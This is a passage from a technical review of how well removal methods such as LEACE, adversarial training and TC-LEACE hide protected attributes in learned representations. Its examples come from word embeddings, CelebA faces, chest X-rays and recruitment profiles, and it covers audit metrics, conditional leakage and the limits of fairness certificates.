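AUROC ≈ Φ( √( (d − 1) / (2 n p (1 − p)) ) )

In the formula, d is the length of the list, n is the number of records used to fit LEACE, p is the share of them with the attribute, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The formula assumes that the data in each group follow a bell curve and that the signal was strong before removal. A real probe would do somewhat worse because it has to learn the leftover direction from its own data. For lists of 768 numbers and 5,000 applicants, half of them women, the formula gives 0.71. With 100,000 applicants, it gives 0.55. A small platform could apply LEACE correctly, see 0.5 in its own check, and still send out lists from which a linear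 probe can predict sex fairly well.

### Accuracy, AUROC and V-information

Testers report leakage in different units, and the choice of unit affects how serious the leakage looks. Suppose 10% of the applicants in a pool are women, and a probe gives each applicant a score. Men's and women's scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the women's average is 1.19 higher.

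| Measure | Without the lists | With the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| V-information | 0 bits | 0.085 of a possible 0.47 bits |

Accuracy is the share of applicants whose sex the probe guesses correctly. Always guessing "man" is right for 90% of applicants. Few women score high enough to make "woman" the better guess, so using the lists raises accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. A developer who reported only accuracy could present this as almost complete removal. Accuracy works better when the tester balances the groups, as Elazar and Goldberg did, so that chance accuracy is 50%.

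AUROC depends only on the order of the probe's scores, not on a cut-off or on how common each group is, so it is suitable for comparing attributes of different frequency. In the example, it shows that an employer who sorted applicants by the probe's score would find most of the women near the top. An AUROC clearly below 0.5 is also evidence of leakage, since reversing the order turns 0.4 into 0.6.

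V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures how much the lists help a stated class of predictors, V:

V-information = (lowest log loss of a constant guess) − (lowest log loss of any predictor in V that sees the list)

Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. In the example, the constant guess has a loss of 0.47 bits, because a pool with so few women leaves little uncertainty about anyone's sex. The lists reduce this loss by 0.085 bits, or 18%.

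V-information has the advantage that anyone reporting it must name V. In the earlier example, where group A had the values ±1 and group B had ±3, the V-information is 0 bits if V contains only logistic regressions and 1 bit, the maximum, if V also contains functions of the absolute value. Linear guardedness implies zero V-information for logistic regression. The tester estimates V-information by subtracting the trained probe's log loss on part C from that of a constant guess. The estimate is usually too low, because training rarely finds the best predictor in V, and it can be negative if the probe is overconfident.

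An auditor would benefit from asking for both AUROC and log loss from the same probes. Accuracy is mainly useful for comparison with older work, much of which reports no other metric.

### Word embeddings and the gender direction

The earliest well-known failures involved two sets of word embeddings whose developers said they had removed most gender bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted a gender direction. Zhao and colleagues trained an embedding called GN-GloVe to concentrate gender in the last number of each word's vector, so that users could drop that number. Both groups measured bias by a word's component along a gender direction, the quantity their methods were designed to reduce.

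Gonen and Goldberg used clustering instead of that measure. They took the 500 words most biased toward men in the original embedding and the 500 most biased toward women, then used a standard algorithm to split the 1,000 words into two groups by similarity, without labels. Before debiasing, the groups matched the words' gender bias with 99.9% accuracy. Removing the gender direction lowered the accuracy only to 92.5%. For GN-GloVe, it was 85.6%, compared with 100% for an ordinary embedding trained on the same text.

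Gonen and Goldberg (2019) trained a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel to predict the gender bias of words from their debiased embeddings, using 1,000 strongly biased words for training and 4,000 others for testing. Accuracy was 88.88% after debiasing with the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, down from 98.25%, and 96.53% with GN-GloVe, down from 98.65%. Measured as accuracy above the 50% expected by chance, about 81% of the leakage remained with the first method and 96% with the second.

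The labels in these experiments came from the gender direction of the original embedding, so a high score before debiasing was almost guaranteed. The scores after debiasing measure how well the rest of a word's vector can replace the deleted component. It can do so because related words stay close together. For example, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". The experiments used the most biased words in the vocabulary, so the percentages would probably be lower for average words.

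### A defeated adversary and a fresh probe

Elazar and Goldberg found a different failure in adversarial training. In their race experiment, described in the previous section, a fresh probe beat chance even though the adversary no longer could. They repeated the comparison in three other settings, where the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. Chance was 50% throughout.

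| Attribute | Fresh probe, no adversarial training | Fresh probe, after adversarial training | Share of leakage left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 84% |
| Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 78% |

For gender and age, the adversary ended within half a percentage point of chance, so removal looked nearly perfect when most of the leakage remained. The gender and age data came from only 436 users with up to 1,000 tweets each, and the paper describes the split in numbers of tweets, not users. Some of the probe's success may therefore come from recognizing individual writing styles. That would affect both columns of percentages, but it wouldn't explain why the adversary did so much worse than the fresh probe.

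A probe can also be close to chance on average but accurate on a small share of examples. In the original race experiment, Elazar and Goldberg trained ten probes and looked for tweets for which at least nine made the same prediction. They found 946 among roughly 10,000, and the prediction was right for about 776 of them, or 82%. These tweets tended to contain rarer words, and the researchers suspect the encoder had seen those words too rarely to neutralize them. An auditor who has the individual scores should therefore check a probe's accuracy on its most confident predictions as well as its average accuracy.

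### Linear success and nonlinear failure

By 2023, developers could reliably prevent linear probes from recovering a removed attribute. *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) compared several removal methods on GloVe word embeddings, using a linear and a nonlinear support vector machine to predict whether a word was biased toward men or women. The paper's own method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), trains a small neural network to predict the attribute, moves every embedding to the boundary where that network is undecided, and repeats this with a new network. RLACE looks for the best linear projection by training it against a linear classifier, and kernelized concept erasure (KCE) extends this approach to nonlinear features.

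| Method | Accuracy of linear probe | Accuracy of nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| RLACE | 53.8% | 92.5% |
| KCE | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% |

With the nonlinear probe, at least 85% of the leakage remained for the three older methods and about 40% for IGBP. A reader who saw only the middle column would conclude that all four methods had removed most of the gender information and that IGBP was unremarkable. KCE did worst on the nonlinear probe even though its developers designed it for nonlinear information. Iskander and colleagues note that its protection fails against other adversaries, even ones that use the same type of kernel with different parameters.

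The CelebA experiment of November 2026 shows the same contrast with current image models. He and colleagues applied LEACE to lists from four widely used models and tested whether probes could still recover attributes such as eyeglasses, blond hair or sex. These are the average AUROCs, with the range covering the four models:

- 0.5 exactly for a linear probe trained and scored on the data used to fit LEACE;
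- 0.538 to 0.554 for a linear probe trained and scored on other people;
- 0.863 to 0.903 for a neural network trained and scored on other people.

All three rows describe the same removal step applied to the same image models. The small rise from the first row to the second is about what estimation error would cause. The researchers fitted LEACE on roughly 93,000 photographs at a time, for which the formula above gives 0.55 if half of the people have the attribute. The jump to the third row occurs because, for an attribute with two values, LEACE deletes at most one of the 768 directions in these lists, so a network that can combine the others in nonlinear ways loses little. Fitting LEACE on more data would bring the second figure closer to 0.5 but would not prevent the jump to the third.

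The result is consistent with the theorem behind LEACE, but it shows that a platform would be wrong to conclude from that theorem that its lists no longer reveal sex.

### The chest X-ray comparison

In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues reported a broader comparison on chest X-rays. They tried 51 settings of various removal methods on a model that detects edema, and recorded the best result that any probe achieved in predicting the patient's sex. The table shows a selection of the results, with ranges across settings.

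| Treatment | AUROC for sex | AUROC for edema |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.840 |
| LEACE | 0.962–0.963 | 0.836–0.838 |
| LEACE applied to random nonlinear features | 0.831–0.905 | 0.818–0.836 |
| LEOPARD | 0.834–0.876 | 0.829–0.834 |
| MMD penalty during training | 0.514–0.650 | 0.802–0.819 |
| Obliviator | 0.500–0.514 | 0.749–0.759 |
| Same output for every patient | 0.502 | 0.500 |

LEACE made no measurable difference to the strongest probe. Adding random nonlinear features before LEACE helped somewhat, but again linear probes were near chance while others were not. Only treatments that also reduced the model's ability to detect edema brought the sex probe close to 0.5. The last row is a control and confirms that the probes score about 0.5 when the lists contain no information. Since a useless representation can easily get a perfect leakage score, a leakage test should always come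 with a measure of task performance.

In a separate experiment on the same collection of X-rays, the researchers repeated adversarial training with eight adversary strengths and five random starting points. In the tabulated results, newly trained probes could still predict sex with an average AUROC of about 0.95. Standard adversarial training had left nearly all the leakage in place, eight years after Elazar and Goldberg warned against trusting it.

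The 51-setting table is exploratory, with one training run per setting and only one disease, and Parikh and colleagues state that it does not show a general failure of the methods. Their references for LEOPARD and Obliviator are not to the papers that introduced those methods, so the versions they tested may differ from the originals. The table is good evidence that these particular lists leaked, but weaker evidence for ranking the methods.

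### CVs without names and pronouns

Many employers remove gender from text before a model turns it into numbers. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, using 24,000 synthetic candidate profiles. Each profile had a short biography in two versions, one complete and one without names, pronouns and titles. The researchers converted both versions into lists of numbers with nine embedding models, from simple word averages to two commercial OpenAI models, and trained a neural network to predict the candidate's gender from these lists.

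Its accuracy was between 96.9% and 99.5% on the complete biographies and between 74.5% and 80.2% on the scrubbed ones. Chance was 50%, so scrubbing removed about half of the leakage or a little less. On scrubbed text, accuracy was highest with the larger OpenAI model and lowest with fastText, which averages fixed word vectors. The test set had 4,800 profiles, which gives each accuracy a margin of roughly 1.2 percentage points. The top model is clearly separated from the bottom one, but most of those in between are too close to rank.

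The network also received structured data about each candidate, such as education, experience and language skills. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys don't give the network's accuracy on the structured data alone, so the biographies may not account for all of the remaining leakage. The cues in synthetic biographies may also be more regular than those in real ones. The general finding agrees with what Parasurama and Sedoc found in real résumés.

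Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys then applied adversarial training to both versions. They evaluated it by comparing the suitability scores of men and women, and did not report a new gender probe on the resulting lists. Their results can therefore support a claim about decisions, but do not show how much gender information those lists still contained.

### Why developers' own tests tend to look good

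Even when developers are honest, their tests can make a removal method look better than it is, because the removal step often optimizes the same quantity that the test measures. Examples include bias scores for word embeddings and an adversary's accuracy at the end of training. Elazar and Goldberg criticized earlier work by Li and colleagues on private text representations for reporting only the adversary's accuracy without training a second classifier.

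Stopping rules have a similar effect. Several methods work in rounds, and the developer decides when to stop. Iskander and colleagues choose the number of rounds for IGBP using measures such as accuracy or fairness. If a developer stops as soon as a probe's score is low, that score is partly the result of selection, and a new probe on new people will tend to score higher. To their credit, Iskander and colleagues tested IGBP with a different type of classifier from the one it uses internally, and they reported the 69.9% that this classifier reached.

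A developer may spend months tuning a removal method and then test it with a probe in its default settings, whereas an attacker would put that effort into the probe. Even critical studies can understate leakage by tuning their probes too little. He et al. used a modest network with two hidden layers and tuned little beyond when to stop training, so a determined attacker might exceed the 0.863 to 0.903 they reported.

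When researchers propose a new method, their comparisons may overstate leakage from older methods and understate leakage from their own, because they benefit if older methods leak and they know their own method best. IGBP has by far the lowest nonlinear leakage in a table that its developers compiled. He et al. also propose a new method, a variant of LEACE. The finding that LEACE leaves nonlinear information is still secure, because the theory predicts that this can happen and separate teams have measured it on faces and on X-rays.

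Some remedies require few resources. He and colleagues used 20% of the people in CelebA for exploration and sealed the other 80% until they had written down their hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules. One CelebA run, including fitting the removal step and training and scoring all the probes, took 50 seconds on average on a single AI processor, so a lack of resources is a poor reason to publish a removal claim without testing it with a fresh nonlinear probe.

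### What a successful or failed probe establishes

If a probe predicts the protected attribute Z well on new people and the controls behave as they should, the representations leak Z, because the probe is itself a working method of extracting it. It doesn't matter how the tester found the probe, provided that the test data played no part in the search.

A leakage test also shows how unequal decisions could become. Suppose a probe, at some cut-off, labels 75% of women and 25% of men as women. An employer who rejected everyone labelled as a woman would have a demographic parity gap of 0.50. The largest gap any employer could produce from the platform's lists is therefore at least 0.50, regardless of how its customers currently use them.

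A probe that fails to recover the protected attribute does not set an upper limit on leakage. The probe may be the wrong kind, as the linear probes were on CelebA. It may be the right kind but train badly, as some of Akbari and colleagues' neural networks did. Or the tester may have too few records, as Simai and colleagues did in their smaller samples. Adding more kinds of probe makes a leak less likely to go undetected, but no finite set of probes covers every function a recipient could compute.

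When a test fails to recover the protected attribute, the report should state which probes the tester tried, how many people the probes were trained on, how they scored on untouched lists, and the upper end of the interval for their scores on treated ones. Another team can check, and perhaps overturn, a claim such as "The best of six types of probe, trained on 20,000 applicants, had an AUROC of at most 0.53." The report should also be dated, because an employer that has received the lists can keep them and try a better probe a year later, when the platform can no longer take them back.

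## Leakage among people with the same task label

Most of the tests described so far measure how well a probe predicts Z across everyone in the data. This can mislead if Z is associated with the task label Y. Suppose a hospital shares representations computed from its chest X-rays so that other hospitals can train a detector for pneumothorax (Y), which is air trapped around a lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube (Z), which drains the air and shows up on the X-ray. The hospital wants to keep this invasive treatment private. But any representation that reveals a pneumothorax is also evidence of a tube, and no removal step can change that without spoiling the detector.

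He and colleagues separate two sources of inference. Imputation uses only the association between Y and Z, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can do it without the list. Conditional leakage is what can be inferred about Z from the list among people with the same task label. A removal step can reduce conditional leakage while leaving the detector useful, but a probe's score over the whole population combines imputation and conditional leakage.

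The distinction comes from research on attacks against trained models. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) tests attacks that pick out the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic from a set of Texas hospital records. An attacker with 5,000 other records from the same population, but no access to the model, was correct for 62% of its picks. Full access to the model's internals raised this only to 64%. With just 50 other records, the same access raised accuracy from 24% to 50%. The attacker therefore learned a great deal about the population from the model when it had few records, but almost nothing new when it had many. Jayaraman and Evans let their attackers use everything else in a person's record, whereas He and colleagues count only inference from the task label as imputation.

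### What the labels give away

An early way to allow for imputation was to measure how well the correct labels predict Z and use the result as a baseline. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) did this in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* for two collections of photographs, COCO, which is labeled with objects, and imSitu, which is labeled with activities. They trained one network to guess a person's gender from the labels alone and called its accuracy dataset leakage. They trained another to guess it from the outputs of an image-recognition model and called its accuracy model leakage. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in both cases.

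| Source of the guess | COCO | imSitu |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 67.7% | 68.3% |
| Correct labels with random errors, as inaccurate as the model | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Model outputs | 70.5% | 76.9% |

The middle row is the fairer baseline, because a model that makes mistakes should reveal less about gender than the correct labels do. The choice of baseline can change whether a model appears to leak more than the labels. After adversarial training on COCO, model leakage was 64.9%, below the 67.7% for correct labels but above the 60.4% for labels with the same error rate as the new model. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the model's outputs were continuous scores, while the labels were only yes or no.

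Wang and colleagues also discarded photographs until each label was about equally common among men and women. Dataset leakage fell to between 53% and 54%, but model leakage was still 63.2% on COCO and 74.8% on imSitu. They suspect that the models relied on unlabeled things, such as children in photographs of people cooking. Balancing the labels therefore removes most of the leakage that comes from the labels themselves, but can leave leakage among people with the same label.

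### Least-privilege learning

Nobody can use a system without revealing at least the result it computes. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call whatever the task label reveals about another attribute the fundamental leakage of the task. They then ask whether a representation can reveal only that. Their definition adapts a rule from computer security, under which each program gets only the access it needs. A representation satisfies it with parameter γ if, for every attribute S a person might have,

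P(best guess of S from the list and Y is right) / P(best guess of S from Y alone is right) ≤ 2^γ

When γ = 0, the list reveals nothing beyond the label. Stadler and colleagues measure the list's usefulness in the same units, as the factor by which it improves the best guess of Y. They prove that this factor cannot exceed 2^γ if every input leaves some doubt about its label. Suppose the recruitment platform's lists let an employer predict suitability correctly for 80% of applicants instead of 50%, a factor of 1.6. Then the lists make some other attribute easier to guess by a factor of about 1.6 or more, even for someone who already knows who is suitable.

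The assumption that the X-ray leaves some doubt about the label matters, because if the X-ray fully determined the label, a hospital could release just the label. When there is doubt, the hospital can release only an estimate, which contains information about the X-ray that the true label does not.

The theorem does not identify which attribute leaks. It could be sex or a combination of features that nobody would consider sensitive, so removing one named attribute may still be possible. But the theorem does rule out a useful representation that reveals its task and nothing else. Stadler and colleagues illustrated this with about 13,000 photographs of faces and 12 attributes, using each attribute in turn as the task. For each task, they found the attribute that leaked most and trained the model to hide it. That attribute's leakage fell, but each time the lists improved guesses of some other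 attribute more than guesses of the task label. Showing that a platform's lists no longer reveal sex therefore does not show whether they reveal ethnicity or age.

### The imputation ceiling

For a single named attribute, He and colleagues calculate how far imputation can go. Let β be the difference in how common the task label is between people with and without the attribute:

β = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)

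The highest AUROC that anyone can reach from the label alone is

imputation ceiling = 0.5 + |β| / 2

Their medical data are 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, on which experts had marked both pneumothoraces and chest tubes.

| | Tube | No tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 | 3,196 |
| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 | 16,041 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 | 19,237 |

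A pneumothorax is present in 1,253 of the 1,423 X-rays with a tube (88.1%) and in 1,943 of the 17,814 without one (10.9%). β is therefore about 0.77 and the ceiling about 0.886.

The ceiling comes from comparing pairs of X-rays, one with a tube and one without, and guessing that the tube is in the one with a pneumothorax. The guess is right for 78.4% of pairs and wrong for 1.3%. In the other 20.3%, both X-rays have the same diagnosis, so the label cannot separate them and each pair counts as half a success. This gives a ceiling of 0.886.

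If there is no conditional leakage, a list is only a noisy copy of the label for predicting Z, so the ceiling also applies to attackers who use the lists. An AUROC above the ceiling therefore proves conditional leakage, but a lower one doesn't show whether there is any, because only a fifth of the pairs share a diagnosis and the rest dominate the score. The second attacker in this table is invented, but the pairs come from the Dunedin data.

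| Attacker | AUROC, same diagnosis (20% of pairs) | AUROC, different diagnoses (80% of pairs) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the diagnosis | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Has the lists but not the diagnosis | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The second attacker learns a lot about tubes from the lists that the diagnosis does not reveal, yet the overall score is lower. If this attacker also learned the diagnosis, it could combine the two sources.

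Researchers still read a score below the label-only baseline as a sign of safety. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) trained a system to send compressed photographs of faces from which the receiver can tell whether a person is smiling but not the person's sex. Their attacker guessed sex from the received data with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% for the best guess from the smiling label alone. They concluded that the data reveal no more than the task prediction does. But another of their attackers reached 57.4% using only the system's smile predictions, which anyone with the received data can compute, so the first attack was not the best available.

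He and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only people with the same task label. They give the attacker the true label as well as the list, compute the AUROC for Z separately within each label group, and average the results, weighted by the number of pairs in each group, to get what they call the conditional AUROC. Imputation alone gives exactly 0.5, so anything reliably higher is conditional leakage. A score of 0.5 does not prove that there is none, for the same reasons as with any other probe. The average can also hide a group in which the attack works well, so He and colleagues recommend reporting each group's AUROC too.

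### Why one eraser cannot satisfy both conditions

LEACE makes the average list the same for people with and without the attribute, a condition that He and colleagues call global linear guardedness. Task-conditional linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal among people with the same task label. They prove that if β is not zero, a representation that satisfies both conditions cannot contain a linear signal for the task.

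To prove this, suppose a weighted sum of the numbers in the list averages 1 for X-rays with a pneumothorax and 0 for those without, whether or not there is a tube. This score has a task signal and satisfies the conditional requirement. Since 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a pneumothorax, their average score is 0.88. The average for those without a tube is 0.11. The difference is β, or 0.77, but global guardedness requires it to be zero. In general, if the average scores with and without a pneumothorax are g₁ and g₀, the difference between X-rays with and without a tube is β(g₁ − g₀). This is zero only if β is zero or g₁ equals g₀, and if g₁ equals g₀, the score has no task signal.

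An eraser that imposes global guardedness and keeps the task signal must therefore create a difference within the diagnoses. If the score still rises by 1 with a pneumothorax, the eraser has to lower it by 0.77 for everyone with a tube:

| Average score | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Tube | 0.23 | −0.77 |
| No tube | 1 | 0 |

Both rows now average about 0.11, as global guardedness requires. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the score to guess who has a tube. The score is also less useful for detecting pneumothorax, because a pneumothorax with a tube now scores almost the same as a healthy chest. The real data showed the same effect. A linear detector distinguished X-rays with both a pneumothorax and a tube from X-rays with neither with an AUROC of about 0.95 before LEACE and about 0.61 after.

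Stronger erasure does not resolve the conflict. He and colleagues show that if β is not zero, any representation that is fully independent of Z but contains information about Y must depend on Z among people with the same label. This is why full independence rules out equalized odds for useful predictions (see the first section). Simai and colleagues avoid the conflict in their theorem by assuming that everything worth keeping is independent of Z, which is not true of pneumothorax and chest tubes.

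Even when β is zero, full independence does not protect Z from someone who knows the label. Suppose that half of the platform's applicants are women, that half of each sex is suitable, and that the list is a single number:

| Applicant | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | 1 |
| Man | 1 | 0 |

This number is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two bits, sex and suitability. Half of the women and half of the men have a 1, so the number is independent of sex, and no probe given only the number can predict sex better than a coin toss. However, an employer who knows from interviews which applicants are suitable can use the number to work out everyone's sex without error. The number alone is useless for predicting suitability, but a longer list could contain it alongside useful numbers.

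### How the chest X-rays passed both audits

He and colleagues used RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, to compute lists for the Dunedin X-rays. They applied LEACE to these lists and then ran two common audits.

The audit that trains and scores a linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE gave an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as it must. In the comparison with the label, an attacker trained to find tubes without knowing the diagnosis reached 0.804, well below the ceiling of 0.886. The score of a neural network trained on the same lists to detect pneumothorax predicted tubes with an AUROC of 0.880, also below the ceiling. A hospital that relied on these two audits would have concluded that its lists contained no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis.

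The conditional AUROC was 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797). It had been 0.870 on the untouched lists, so about 73% of the conditional leakage above chance remained. Results were similar for two other image models, where neural-network attackers reached 0.723 and 0.731.

An orthogonalization method that Weber and colleagues proposed for chest X-rays increased the leakage. The method estimates the part of each list that the protected attribute explains and subtracts it. With RAD-DINO, it raised a neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944, and with another model from 0.803 to 0.946. The method subtracts the whole average difference between X-rays with and without a tube, including the part due to pneumothorax. It therefore shifts the lists for X-rays with a tube away from the others that share their diagnosis.

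### Task-conditional LEACE

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), a variant that directly targets leakage among people with the same task label. Standard LEACE deletes the direction in which the representations covary with Z over the whole population. That covariance comes partly from differences among people with the same label and partly from the association between the label and Z. TC-LEACE measures the covariance with Z separately for each label and deletes only those directions, at most two for a yes-or-no label. It uses the LEACE formula with a different projection P.

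The hospital needs Y and Z for the X-rays it uses to fit the method, but it can then apply the same transformation to every list without knowing either. Eid and colleagues had also erased the protected attribute within each task label, but they fitted a separate LEACE projection for each label and needed a predicted label to choose which projection to apply.

On the fitting data, TC-LEACE guarantees that among people with the same label, every weighted sum of the features has the same average for those with and without the attribute. By design, it keeps the association between the features and the attribute that arises through the label, so it would fail an audit for global linear guardedness.

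| AUROC on the Dunedin X-rays | Untouched lists | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, whole population | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, conditional | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, conditional, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear detector | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE reduced the linear detector's loss from 0.176 to 0.042, or by 76%, with almost the same conditional leakage as LEACE. An auditor who looked only at the first row would wrongly rate TC-LEACE as the leakier method. When He and colleagues compared only X-rays without tubes, TC-LEACE still had a higher AUROC than LEACE (0.854 against 0.808). The gain therefore probably didn't come only from keeping tubes as a shortcut, though detectors are known to use them as a sign of pneumothorax.

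The gain is much smaller for hospitals that train neural networks, which lost only 0.021 with LEACE and 0.015 with TC-LEACE. Neural networks can still find the tubes, too. He and colleagues tested how much of this was due to estimation error by fitting the erasers on the same lists they released. With this fitting, a linear attacker was at chance within both diagnoses after TC-LEACE (0.502 and 0.483), but a neural network still had a conditional AUROC of 0.655. He and colleagues offer no nonlinear method with a conditional target, and suggest access restrictions and data-use agreements where nonlinear attacks are a concern.

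### How much the evidence supports

He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of facial attributes in CelebA, the study's other dataset, using one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as Z, with |β| between 0 and 0.684. After LEACE, conditional leakage was high for all four image models, with average AUROCs between 0.860 and 0.900. But the conditional AUROC differed from the whole-population AUROC by only about 0.003 on average, and by 0.008 to 0.010 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. When the association was weak, an auditor would have learned nearly the same thing from a nonlinear probe over the whole population.

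He and colleagues predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce the part of the linear detector's loss that comes from comparing people who differ in Z, but their CelebA results did not confirm this. Averaged over all pairs, this loss fell from between 0.011 and 0.014 to between 0.004 and 0.007, but the fall was not statistically significant. After correction for twelve tests, the p-values were between 0.056 and 0.109, above the threshold of 0.05. TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss in the third of pairs with the strongest associations and increased it very slightly in the third with the weakest. This pattern fits the theory, but the main evidence for the method comes from the chest X-rays.

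That evidence comes from one hospital and one pair of attributes, and it depends heavily on just 170 X-rays, the only ones that show a tube without a pneumothorax. Each of the five test sets has about 34 of them. The 170 X-rays account for 53% of the weight in the conditional AUROC, which weights each diagnosis by its number of pairs. Each set used to choose between attackers contained only one to nine such X-rays, so He and colleagues had to choose by whole-population performance. They had also explored this dataset before fixing their hypotheses, which they had not done with most of CelebA.

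The evidence that LEACE leaves conditional leakage comes from more than the small group. Among X-rays with a pneumothorax, where each test set has about 250 with a tube and 389 without, even a linear attacker reached 0.604. The exact figure of 0.771 is less certain, as is any difference between LEACE and TC-LEACE smaller than a few hundredths.

### Who decides which inference is permitted

Conditional audits accept imputation as a consequence of the task, but people may not know that it happens. In the Dunedin data, 7% of all X-rays show a tube, compared with 39% of those with a pneumothorax. A patient who agrees to share a pneumothorax diagnosis therefore also reveals that a tube is more likely. Stadler and colleagues give the example of a service that rates the attractiveness of faces, where the rating reveals something about the person's gender. Since nobody can list every attribute a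 label might reveal, they suggest that providers test the most sensitive ones and tell users the result.

The label may itself be unfair. Suppose women and men on the recruitment platform are equally suitable, but recruiters have called back 30% of the men and 20% of the women. If the platform uses callbacks as Y, |β| is 0.10 and the imputation ceiling is 0.55. A conditional audit would then accept an inference that exists only because the recruiters were biased. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, warn more generally that fairness metrics can preserve the bias in the data. Conditioning on Y is much easier to defend when experts have checked the label, as they did for the X-rays, than when it records past decisions.

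Removing leakage among people with the same task label can also remove too much information. One diagnosis covers mild and severe cases, and Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that severity may differ between groups. If women with a disease are sicker on average than men with it, a representation that records severity leaks sex among patients with the same diagnosis. Removing that leakage completely would mean giving similar representations to patients who are not equally ill. Someone has to decide whether the representation may record severity, because this can't be determined by a leakage test.

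The recruitment platform has no clear label to condition on, because its customers use the same lists for different tasks and no single label covers them all. Conditioning on every label at once would permit more inference about group membership with each added label, because several labels together can identify a group even when each is only weakly associated with it. Petersen and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation in which group membership became easier to predict as the number of labels grew. A platform that sells one representation for any purpose therefore has no natural limit on permitted inference, so a whole-population test is the more cautious choice.

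The developer should not decide alone what counts as part of the task in any of these cases, because a broader definition makes its removal step look better. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) propose that organizations justify high-risk inferences in advance by explaining why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the method is accurate. People could later challenge unreasonable inferences. For the hospital, this would mean naming pneumothorax as the task before the audit and publishing β, the ceiling and the number of X-rays in each combination of diagnosis and tube. Patients and regulators could then object to the choice of task and to the result.

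## What a mathematical guarantee can and cannot certify

A certificate is a proved upper bound on leakage or unfairness that holds under stated assumptions and at a stated confidence. A probe that fails to predict Z provides no such bound, however carefully the tester ran it. For the recruitment platform, the most useful certificate would cap the demographic parity gap of every employer at once, including employers who have not signed up yet and those who want to discriminate.

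### The best probe and the worst employer

Such a cap follows from how well the best possible probe predicts Z. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of women whom a probe labels correctly and the share of men, so a coin toss scores 0.5 whatever the mix of the pool. The identity is

largest gap = 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1

The largest gap an employer's rule can produce between the shares of women and men invited is twice the best probe's balanced accuracy, minus 1. This holds because a rule and a probe are both functions that turn each representation into a yes or a no. Suppose a rule invites a share a of the women and a smaller share b of the men. If we read "invite" as "guess woman", the rule is a probe with a balanced accuracy of (a + 1 − b) / 2. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives the gap, a − b. For a rule that favors men, we read "invite" as "guess man".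 Madras and colleagues proved the upper bound this way, and *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) relates the lowest balanced error rate to the statistical distance between the groups.

If 0.55 is the best balanced accuracy anyone could reach on the platform's lists, no employer can have a gap above 0.10. But if 0.55 is only what a tester's probe reached, the largest possible gap is at least 0.10 and could be much larger.

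*TEMPER* (2026), a paper on face-recognition embeddings, likewise argues that a trained classifier's log loss never gives an upper bound on the information in a list.

Even a true cap limits only the difference between two rates, not their ratio. An employer who invites 10% of the men and none of the women stays within a cap of 0.10. A certificate that seems strict can therefore offer little protection when an employer invites few people.

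### What a larger sample can fix

With 1,000 held-out women and 1,000 held-out men, a tester can estimate the balanced accuracy of one fixed probe to within about ±0.02 at 95% confidence. If the estimate is 0.55, the interval is 0.53 to 0.57. For an employer who used that probe as a selection rule, this corresponds to a gap of about 0.06 to 0.14 between the selection rates for women and men. Estimating that gap to within ±0.01 would require about 19,000 people in each group.

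Testing more applicants narrows this interval but doesn't show how far the probe is from the best one. The best probe labels each applicant with the group in which that applicant's list is more common. When each list has hundreds of decimal numbers, nearly every applicant's list is unique, so the tester cannot tell by counting whether it is more common among women or men.

Many published bounds do not give a platform a number it can rely on. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier attempts and identifies several obstacles. Some bounds hold only on average over all the samples a developer might have drawn, and others only as the sample grows without limit. Some assume that the data follow a mixture of bell curves, or that every customer uses one family of classifiers. Many depend on a quantity that nobody can compute, such as the accuracy of the best probe, which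 developers replace with the accuracy of a small neural network. The review supports the case for *FARE*'s own method, but each of these obstacles could leave a customer with a larger gap than the stated bound.

### Counting people in cells

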